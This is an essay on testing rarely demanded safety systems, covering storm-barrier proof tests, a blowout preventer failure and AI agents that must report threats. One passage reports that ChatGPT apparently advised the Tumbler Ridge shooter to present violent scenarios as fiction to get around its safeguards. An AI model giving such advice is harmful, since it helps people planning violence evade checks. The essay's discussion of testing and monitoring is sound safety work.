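The method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a planned attack appears in one conversation in a million, the whole study would contain about one such conversation. For rare cases, testers could make two versions of each real task, one with added facts that call for an alert and one with matched facts that don't. They should edit both versions equally, so that traces of editing don't reveal which one calls for an alert. They can then ask another model to distinguish the edited tasks from untouched ones. If it succeeds much more often than chance, they should revise the added facts.

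A test must also keep the agent's tools from sending a real alarm or deleting real files. OpenAI had another language model imitate the responses of such tools, using 120,000 records of coding agents at work inside the company. At first, a model acting as judge could easily tell the imitated responses from real ones. When the imitating model also had the original record, a copy of the files and examples of earlier tool responses, it fooled the judge 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

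### When a user's threats should reach the police

A company that runs a chatbot has to decide when a user's threats justify a call to the police. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and wounded several others in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Ali's *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy* (July 2026) reports that an investigation found the shooter had made threats on ChatGPT, and that the province was considering legal action against OpenAI. In September, the magazine Mother Jones published what it described as the shooter's conversations with the chatbot. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) notes that the magazine did not disclose its sources.

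An investigator can't tell from the conversations alone who or what made a wrong hold. The investigator also needs to know whether software flagged the account, whether a person read the messages, what threshold the company applied, and who decided whether to contact the police. If the software missed the threat, it needs better detection, but if a manager read the threat and decided not to call the police, the company may need a different threshold. The company should therefore log each of these decisions separately.

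The threshold is hard to set because real plans are rare. Suppose a service has 500 million users, and 50 of them a year write about an attack they intend to carry out. Software that catches 99% of these and wrongly flags one in 100,000 other users produces about 5,000 false reports and 50 true ones. If all went to the police, 99 in 100 would concern someone who planned nothing.

Human reviewers can reduce that number. If they dismiss 99% of the false reports and mistakenly dismiss 10% of the true ones, about 95 reports remain, and about half of those are true. But the company then fails to report 11% of planned attacks to the police, up from 1%. Testing only the software would miss most of these failures, so the company also has to test its reviewers, for example by adding invented threats to the reports they read.

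According to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026), the magazine article says that ChatGPT advised the shooter to present violent scenarios as fiction to get around its safeguards. A matched pair in which the user is planning an attack in one version and claims to be writing a novel in the other would therefore reward an agent for believing a claim that anyone can make. The deciding fact in a pair should be something the user can't simply assert, such as the safety officer's approval in the drill example, and the agent should have a way to check it.

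## Keep the system ready between demands

A system that passes every test in spring can still fail in autumn. While it sits idle, a valve may rust shut, a battery may run down or someone may change a setting. These faults have no visible effect until the part has to work, whether in a test or in a storm. Engineers look for them with *proof tests*, which periodically exercise the idle system. The term is unrelated to mathematical proof.

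### How often to test

Suppose dormant faults appear at random at an average rate of λ per year, and a proof test every *T* years finds and removes them all. At time *t* after a test, the chance that a fault is present is 1 − e^(−λ*t*), which is close to λ*t* when λ*t* is small. This chance rises from zero just after one test to about λ*T* just before the next. If a demand is equally likely at any moment in between, the average is

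pfd ≈ λ*T* / 2.

If a fault occurs once every 50 years on average, the failure rate λ is 0.02 per year. Yearly testing then gives a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.01, which is the norm for the Maeslant barrier, and monthly testing gives about 0.0008.

Few tests find everything. Let *c* be the share of faults that the test can reveal, and *L* the number of years until an overhaul or replacement removes the others. Then

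pfd ≈ *c*λ*T* / 2 + (1 − *c*)λ*L* / 2.

| Test interval | Test reveals every fault | One fault in ten stays hidden for up to 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| One month | 0.0008 | 0.031 |

If the test misses one fault in ten, testing twelve times as often lowers the pfd by only about a fifth. Improving the yearly test so that it misses one fault in twenty would lower the pfd more, to about 0.025. These figures are averages over 30 years, and by the last year the faults that the test misses contribute almost 0.06 by themselves.

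A test can also introduce a fault, for instance when someone forgets to reopen a valve. That fault lasts until the next test. If this happens once in 1,000 tests, it adds 0.001 to the pfd however often the system is tested, which more than doubles the pfd of 0.0008 for monthly testing.

The formula suits parts that wear out or break. A mistake in the software has usually been there since the last update, and a test that missed it once will probably miss it again, so finding it takes different tests.

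### What the yearly closure shows

Rijkswaterstaat tests the Maeslant barrier by closing it once a year, just before the storm season. The Keringhuis, the barrier's visitor centre, announced the 2026 closure for 12 September, and WOS reported a shipping interruption of more than fifteen hours for that closure. Port of Rotterdam's *Nieuwe Waterweg / Hartelkanaal (097/2023)* (2023) gave a similar period for the 2023 test and banned ships from coming within 300 m of the barrier. If each closure took this long, monthly tests would interrupt shipping for nearly eight days a year.

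September is a good month for the test. If storms are spread evenly from October to March, the average storm comes about three and a half months after the test. With λ at 0.02 and a test that finds every fault, the pfd is then about 0.006 instead of 0.01. Testing in mid-April would give about 0.014, because faults could build up over the whole summer.

Staff can test many parts more often without stopping ships, for example by running the pumps while the gates stay in their docks. If monthly tests of this kind found six in ten faults and the yearly closure found the rest, the probability of failure on demand would be about 0.0045.

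A full closure exercises the docks, doors, pumps, valves and drives together, and the commands between the programs. It also produces measurements that staff can compare from year to year. NL Times' *Maeslant barrier ready for storm season* (2013) reports that closing took half an hour that year. In December 2023, the gates took about half an hour to float out and another 50 minutes to sink. A pump that takes a little longer each September may be wearing out, even if the closure succeeds.

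The test takes place in calm weather, so the gates don't have to withstand a high sea and nobody has to reach the site through a gale. Goorden and colleagues write that testing the real barrier in extreme weather is effectively impossible. They also point out that the control system must detect and handle faults correctly during a closure. The test exercises the fault-handling software only if something breaks or staff disable a part on purpose.

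The test also does not require a real decision to close. People choose the date months ahead, so the team knows when to come and the port has planned around the interruption. In December 2023, by contrast, BOS paged the team in the night, and the port had only hours to prepare. Unannounced drills could test the paging and the team's response without closing the waterway.

### Hidden faults in a blowout preventer

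On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst out of a well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killing eleven people. A blowout preventer, a stack of valves and rams for closing the well, sat on the seabed. As a last resort, a pair of blades in it should have cut through the drill pipe and sealed the hole. Either of two control units could trigger the blades.

In its 2014 findings on the device, the US Chemical Safety Board reported wiring faults in both units. One fault had drained a battery and disabled its unit. The other unit probably worked only because it also had a drained battery, which happened to cancel the effect of its wiring fault. Routine tests had revealed neither fault. A test that passes when either unit responds can't show that both work, so testers have to switch off one unit while they test the other.

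The board concluded that the blades probably did close that night, although other investigations put this later. But the pipe had buckled under the pressure in the well and lay off-centre, so the blades punctured it without sealing the well. Even a perfect test of the wiring and batteries would have missed this problem, because the blowout itself caused it. The yearly test of the Maeslant barrier has a similar gap, because it doesn't reproduce the loads of a severe storm.

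### Let the decision software practise

Engineers can exercise BOS's decision-making without closing the barrier. BOS calculates expected water levels all the time, and Rijkswaterstaat's web page for the barrier's operational team lists its models next to other forecasts. Engineers can also run a second copy, such as a new version, on the same live data with its commands disconnected, and record what it would have done. A year of this would expose crashes, missing data and needless decisions to close, but would probably include no real demand for closure.

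Lowering the copy's threshold gives it more practice. Under the Gumbel formula for extreme levels, with a scale of 0.26 m, the sea passes 2.00 m roughly 47 times as often as 3.00 m, or about five times a year. A copy with a 2.00 m threshold would go through the whole decision to close several times each winter without delaying ships. It would not show how the software handles the more extreme levels of a real demand.

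The copy's commands are disconnected, so if engineers later put it into service and forget to connect them, the gates will stay in their docks even when the software makes the right decision. The change to live service should therefore end with a test command that moves a real part.

Rijkswaterstaat has also practised with the whole barrier, when it closed at the lowered threshold of 2.6 m in November 2007. H2O's *Eerste daadwerkelijke sluiting Maeslantkering goed verlopen* (2007) describes three teams, nearly 20 people in all, who stayed on site in case the automatic closure failed. One team handled the hydraulics, one the technology and one the decisions. The closure gave the staff practice too, which a disconnected copy of the software can't do.

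By the same formula, a permanent threshold of 2.6 m would cause a closure about every two years instead of every ten. In 26 years there would be roughly twelve storm closures rather than one or two, still far too few to demonstrate a pfd of 0.01. Each closure would also hold up shipping and could damage the barrier shortly before a dangerous surge. Lowering the threshold for one season, after major changes to the machinery or software, seems better than lowering it permanently.

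### The condition of the Dutch barriers

In October 2026, Rijkswaterstaat rated the condition of its storm surge barriers *matig* (mediocre) for the first time. According to EenVandaag, the rating comes from the agency's report on the state of its infrastructure, which found that the barriers had become less safe over two years. In the covering letter, reproduced in 1848.nl's *Staat van de Infrastructuur Rijkswaterstaat en ProRail 2025* (2026), the minister writes that the agency increasingly needs extra measures to control safety risks.

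Two of the six barriers missed their failure requirement in 2025. The figures are from the annual report of the Delta Fund, the government's fund for flood protection and water supply, on rijksfinancien.nl. The first four requirements limit failures per closure, and the last two limit failures per year.

| Barrier | Requirement | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Maeslant | 1 in 100 | Not calculated |
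| Hartel | 1 in 10 | 1 in 4 |
| Hollandsche IJssel | 1 in 200 | 1 in 1,344 |
| Ramspol | 1 in 100 | 1 in 257 |
| Eastern Scheldt | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Haringvliet | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The two barriers missed their requirements for different reasons. At the Hartel barrier, a defect in the control system made the lock doors too unreliable. The doors have been closed against storm surges since mid-January 2026 and will stay closed until the defect is fixed, so they don't need to close on demand. The Maeslant barrier can't stay closed in the same way because that would shut the port.

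Because of technical defects, Rijkswaterstaat could not show whether the Maeslant barrier's pfd met the norm of 0.01 on 1 October 2025. The test closure usually takes place less than a month before that date, so a recent closure doesn't by itself establish that the pfd is low enough. The barrier may have met the norm, but it was still right to count it as non-compliant, because otherwise an operator could meet any requirement by not calculating the pfd.

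Rijkswaterstaat's Harold van Waveren told EenVandaag that much had improved technically since the report. Staff also watch the barriers more closely. Van Waveren sees the greatest risk in the software, and says that people can ignore it and close a barrier by hand. Such human recovery works only if the manual controls don't share the fault. At the Maeslant barrier, staff can bypass a wrong decision by BOS using a panel of buttons, but the panel belongs to BesW, so a fault in BesW might disable it as well.

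According to Dagblad010's *Rekenkamer* (2026), the Dutch Court of Audit found signs from as early as 1997 that too little money was going to maintenance, and the value of postponed work on infrastructure has more than doubled since 2016. Postponing maintenance can raise λ, the failure rate in the proof-test formula. If λ doubles, the pfd doubles too, unless staff test twice as often. λ keeps rising as parts near the end of their lives, so a pfd calculated from an old value will be too low.

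### Replacing software that few people understand

In 2007, the barrier's staff told H2O that the control system would need replacing between 2012 and 2015. Rijkswaterstaat's *BESW 2030* (2025), a briefing for possible suppliers, gives 2030 as the deadline. It describes maintenance and interim replacements since the 1990s, but says that no attempt to build a complete new system has succeeded, although several conventional types of contract have been tried.

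The project covers only BesW, but Goorden and colleagues mentioned in 2022 that Rijkswaterstaat intended to redesign BOS too. The formal specifications of BOS should make that easier, but they are less useful now that few suppliers understand Z and Promela, the languages they are written in.

Rare use makes this loss of knowledge worse. *BESW 2030* notes that the agency and its suppliers have hardly any staff available for the work, partly because the barrier operates so differently from other structures. In 2007, two of the technical specialists had been there since construction and learned the job on site. New staff can't learn it the same way from a barrier that moves once or twice a year.

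BesW is also so hard to maintain that Rijkswaterstaat leaves improvements undone. It does not meet current legal requirements for machine safety and cybersecurity. Leaving old software alone avoids new mistakes, but known weaknesses remain and the people who could fix them retire. Good automatic tests reduce this problem by making small changes easier to check.

To avoid another failed contract, the agency plans to have up to three suppliers build a trial version of part of the system to show that the pfd they offer is achievable, before one of them wins the contract. The winner will complete the design with Rijkswaterstaat and start building only if both agree on the design, schedule, risks and price. The same company will then maintain the system for 15 years, which should keep some expertise available.

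A trial version can reveal that a design is unworkable, but a few successful runs can't demonstrate a probability of failure on demand of 0.01, so most of the evidence will have to come from proofs and simulation. According to Interreg North Sea's page on the project, Rijkswaterstaat needs reliable software but can't test it on the barrier itself.

Workers will keep the existing cables to the sensors and motors, but they will have to disconnect them all and attach them to new control panels. This work can introduce faults like those in the blowout preventer, which a proof of the software would not have revealed. Each sensor and motor therefore needs its own test after reconnection.

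### What to repeat after a change

Replacing BesW will clearly make most of the old test results unusable. Smaller changes are harder to judge, and "this can't affect the decision" is an easy mistake to make. The following procedure puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to skip a test:

1. Write down every difference from the system that passed the last accepted tests, including settings, data sources, equipment and surroundings.
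2. For each proof, test series and drill, check whether its recorded assumptions still hold. Set aside any result whose assumptions do not.
3. Repeat all automatic checks, even those that seem unrelated to the change.
4. Run the old and new versions on the same demands and near-demands, and have experts judge every case in which they differ.
5. Start a new statistical test series, unless someone can show that the change leaves the pfd claim intact.
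6. If the change affects the machinery, test the real parts before the next storm season.
7. Keep the old version ready for use until the new one has passed.

Comparing the old and new versions can save a lot of work, because nobody has to determine the right answer when they agree. Suppose the old version has a pfd below 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence, and both versions make the same decision in 29,956 new simulated storms drawn from the operational profile. Then they differ in fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands, also at 95% confidence, and the new version's pfd is below 1.1 in 1,000, with at least 90% confidence. If the versions had differed in 12 storms, experts would have had to judge only those 12, but the statistical limit would be weaker.

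The storms have to be new to the developers. A fixed set helps catch old mistakes that return, but after several rounds of repairs the software may handle that set better than it handles real storms.

| Change | What may remain valid | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A pump of the same type | Software proofs and simulated storms | Tests of the pump, its wiring and its controls |
| A new weather model for BOS | Proofs about BOS's response to a given forecast | Forecast errors, calibration and simulated storms |
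| New computers for BesW | The requirements, if they don't depend on the hardware | Code checks, timing, simulated faults and a full closure |
| A new model in an AI agent | Test scenarios and rules enforced by ordinary software | All tests of the agent's decisions |
| A new prompt or tool | The same | All tests of the agent's decisions, and the tool's permissions |

### When an AI agent changes every few months

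The last two rows of the table are strict because engineers usually can't trace how a change to a language model affects one decision. A new version may do better on average but still miss a kind of attack the old one recognised. Even a small edit to the prompt can matter, as harmless rewording did in the tests by Angell and colleagues, so the number of edited words is a poor measure of risk.

A change in the agent's surroundings can also invalidate the evidence. One such change was the configuration error that connected Claude models to the internet. Tests of an agent without internet access can't show what it will do with a connection.

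Frequent updates also prevent experience from accumulating. If an agent gets a new model every two months and meets a demand once in ten years, about 60 versions will serve between one demand and the next. Nearly all will leave service without facing a demand, and one version's success is weak evidence that the next will succeed. The company should therefore lock the model version, so that a supplier can't replace it without notice, and automate the tests well enough to repeat them at every update.

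Comparing two versions of an agent takes more care than comparing two versions of BOS. The same version of an agent may decide differently on a second run, so testers have to compare failure rates over many separate scenarios. Two versions with the same overall failure rate may fail in different scenarios, so testers should also compare results for each type of demand.

Some of the agent's faults arise outside the model. For example, the security desk may change its address, or an administrator may withdraw the agent's permission to send messages. The proof-test formula works well for these faults. If the alarm route breaks once every five years on average, a yearly test gives a pfd of about 0.1 for that route alone, and a weekly test gives about 0.002. A person at the desk should confirm each test alarm, because a message the agent sends may never arrive.

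A supplier may also withdraw the old model before the company has finished testing the new one. The company then has to choose between using an agent without valid test evidence and having no agent. To avoid this, its contract can require the supplier to keep both versions available long enough for the company to run all the tests, fix any problems they reveal and run them again.
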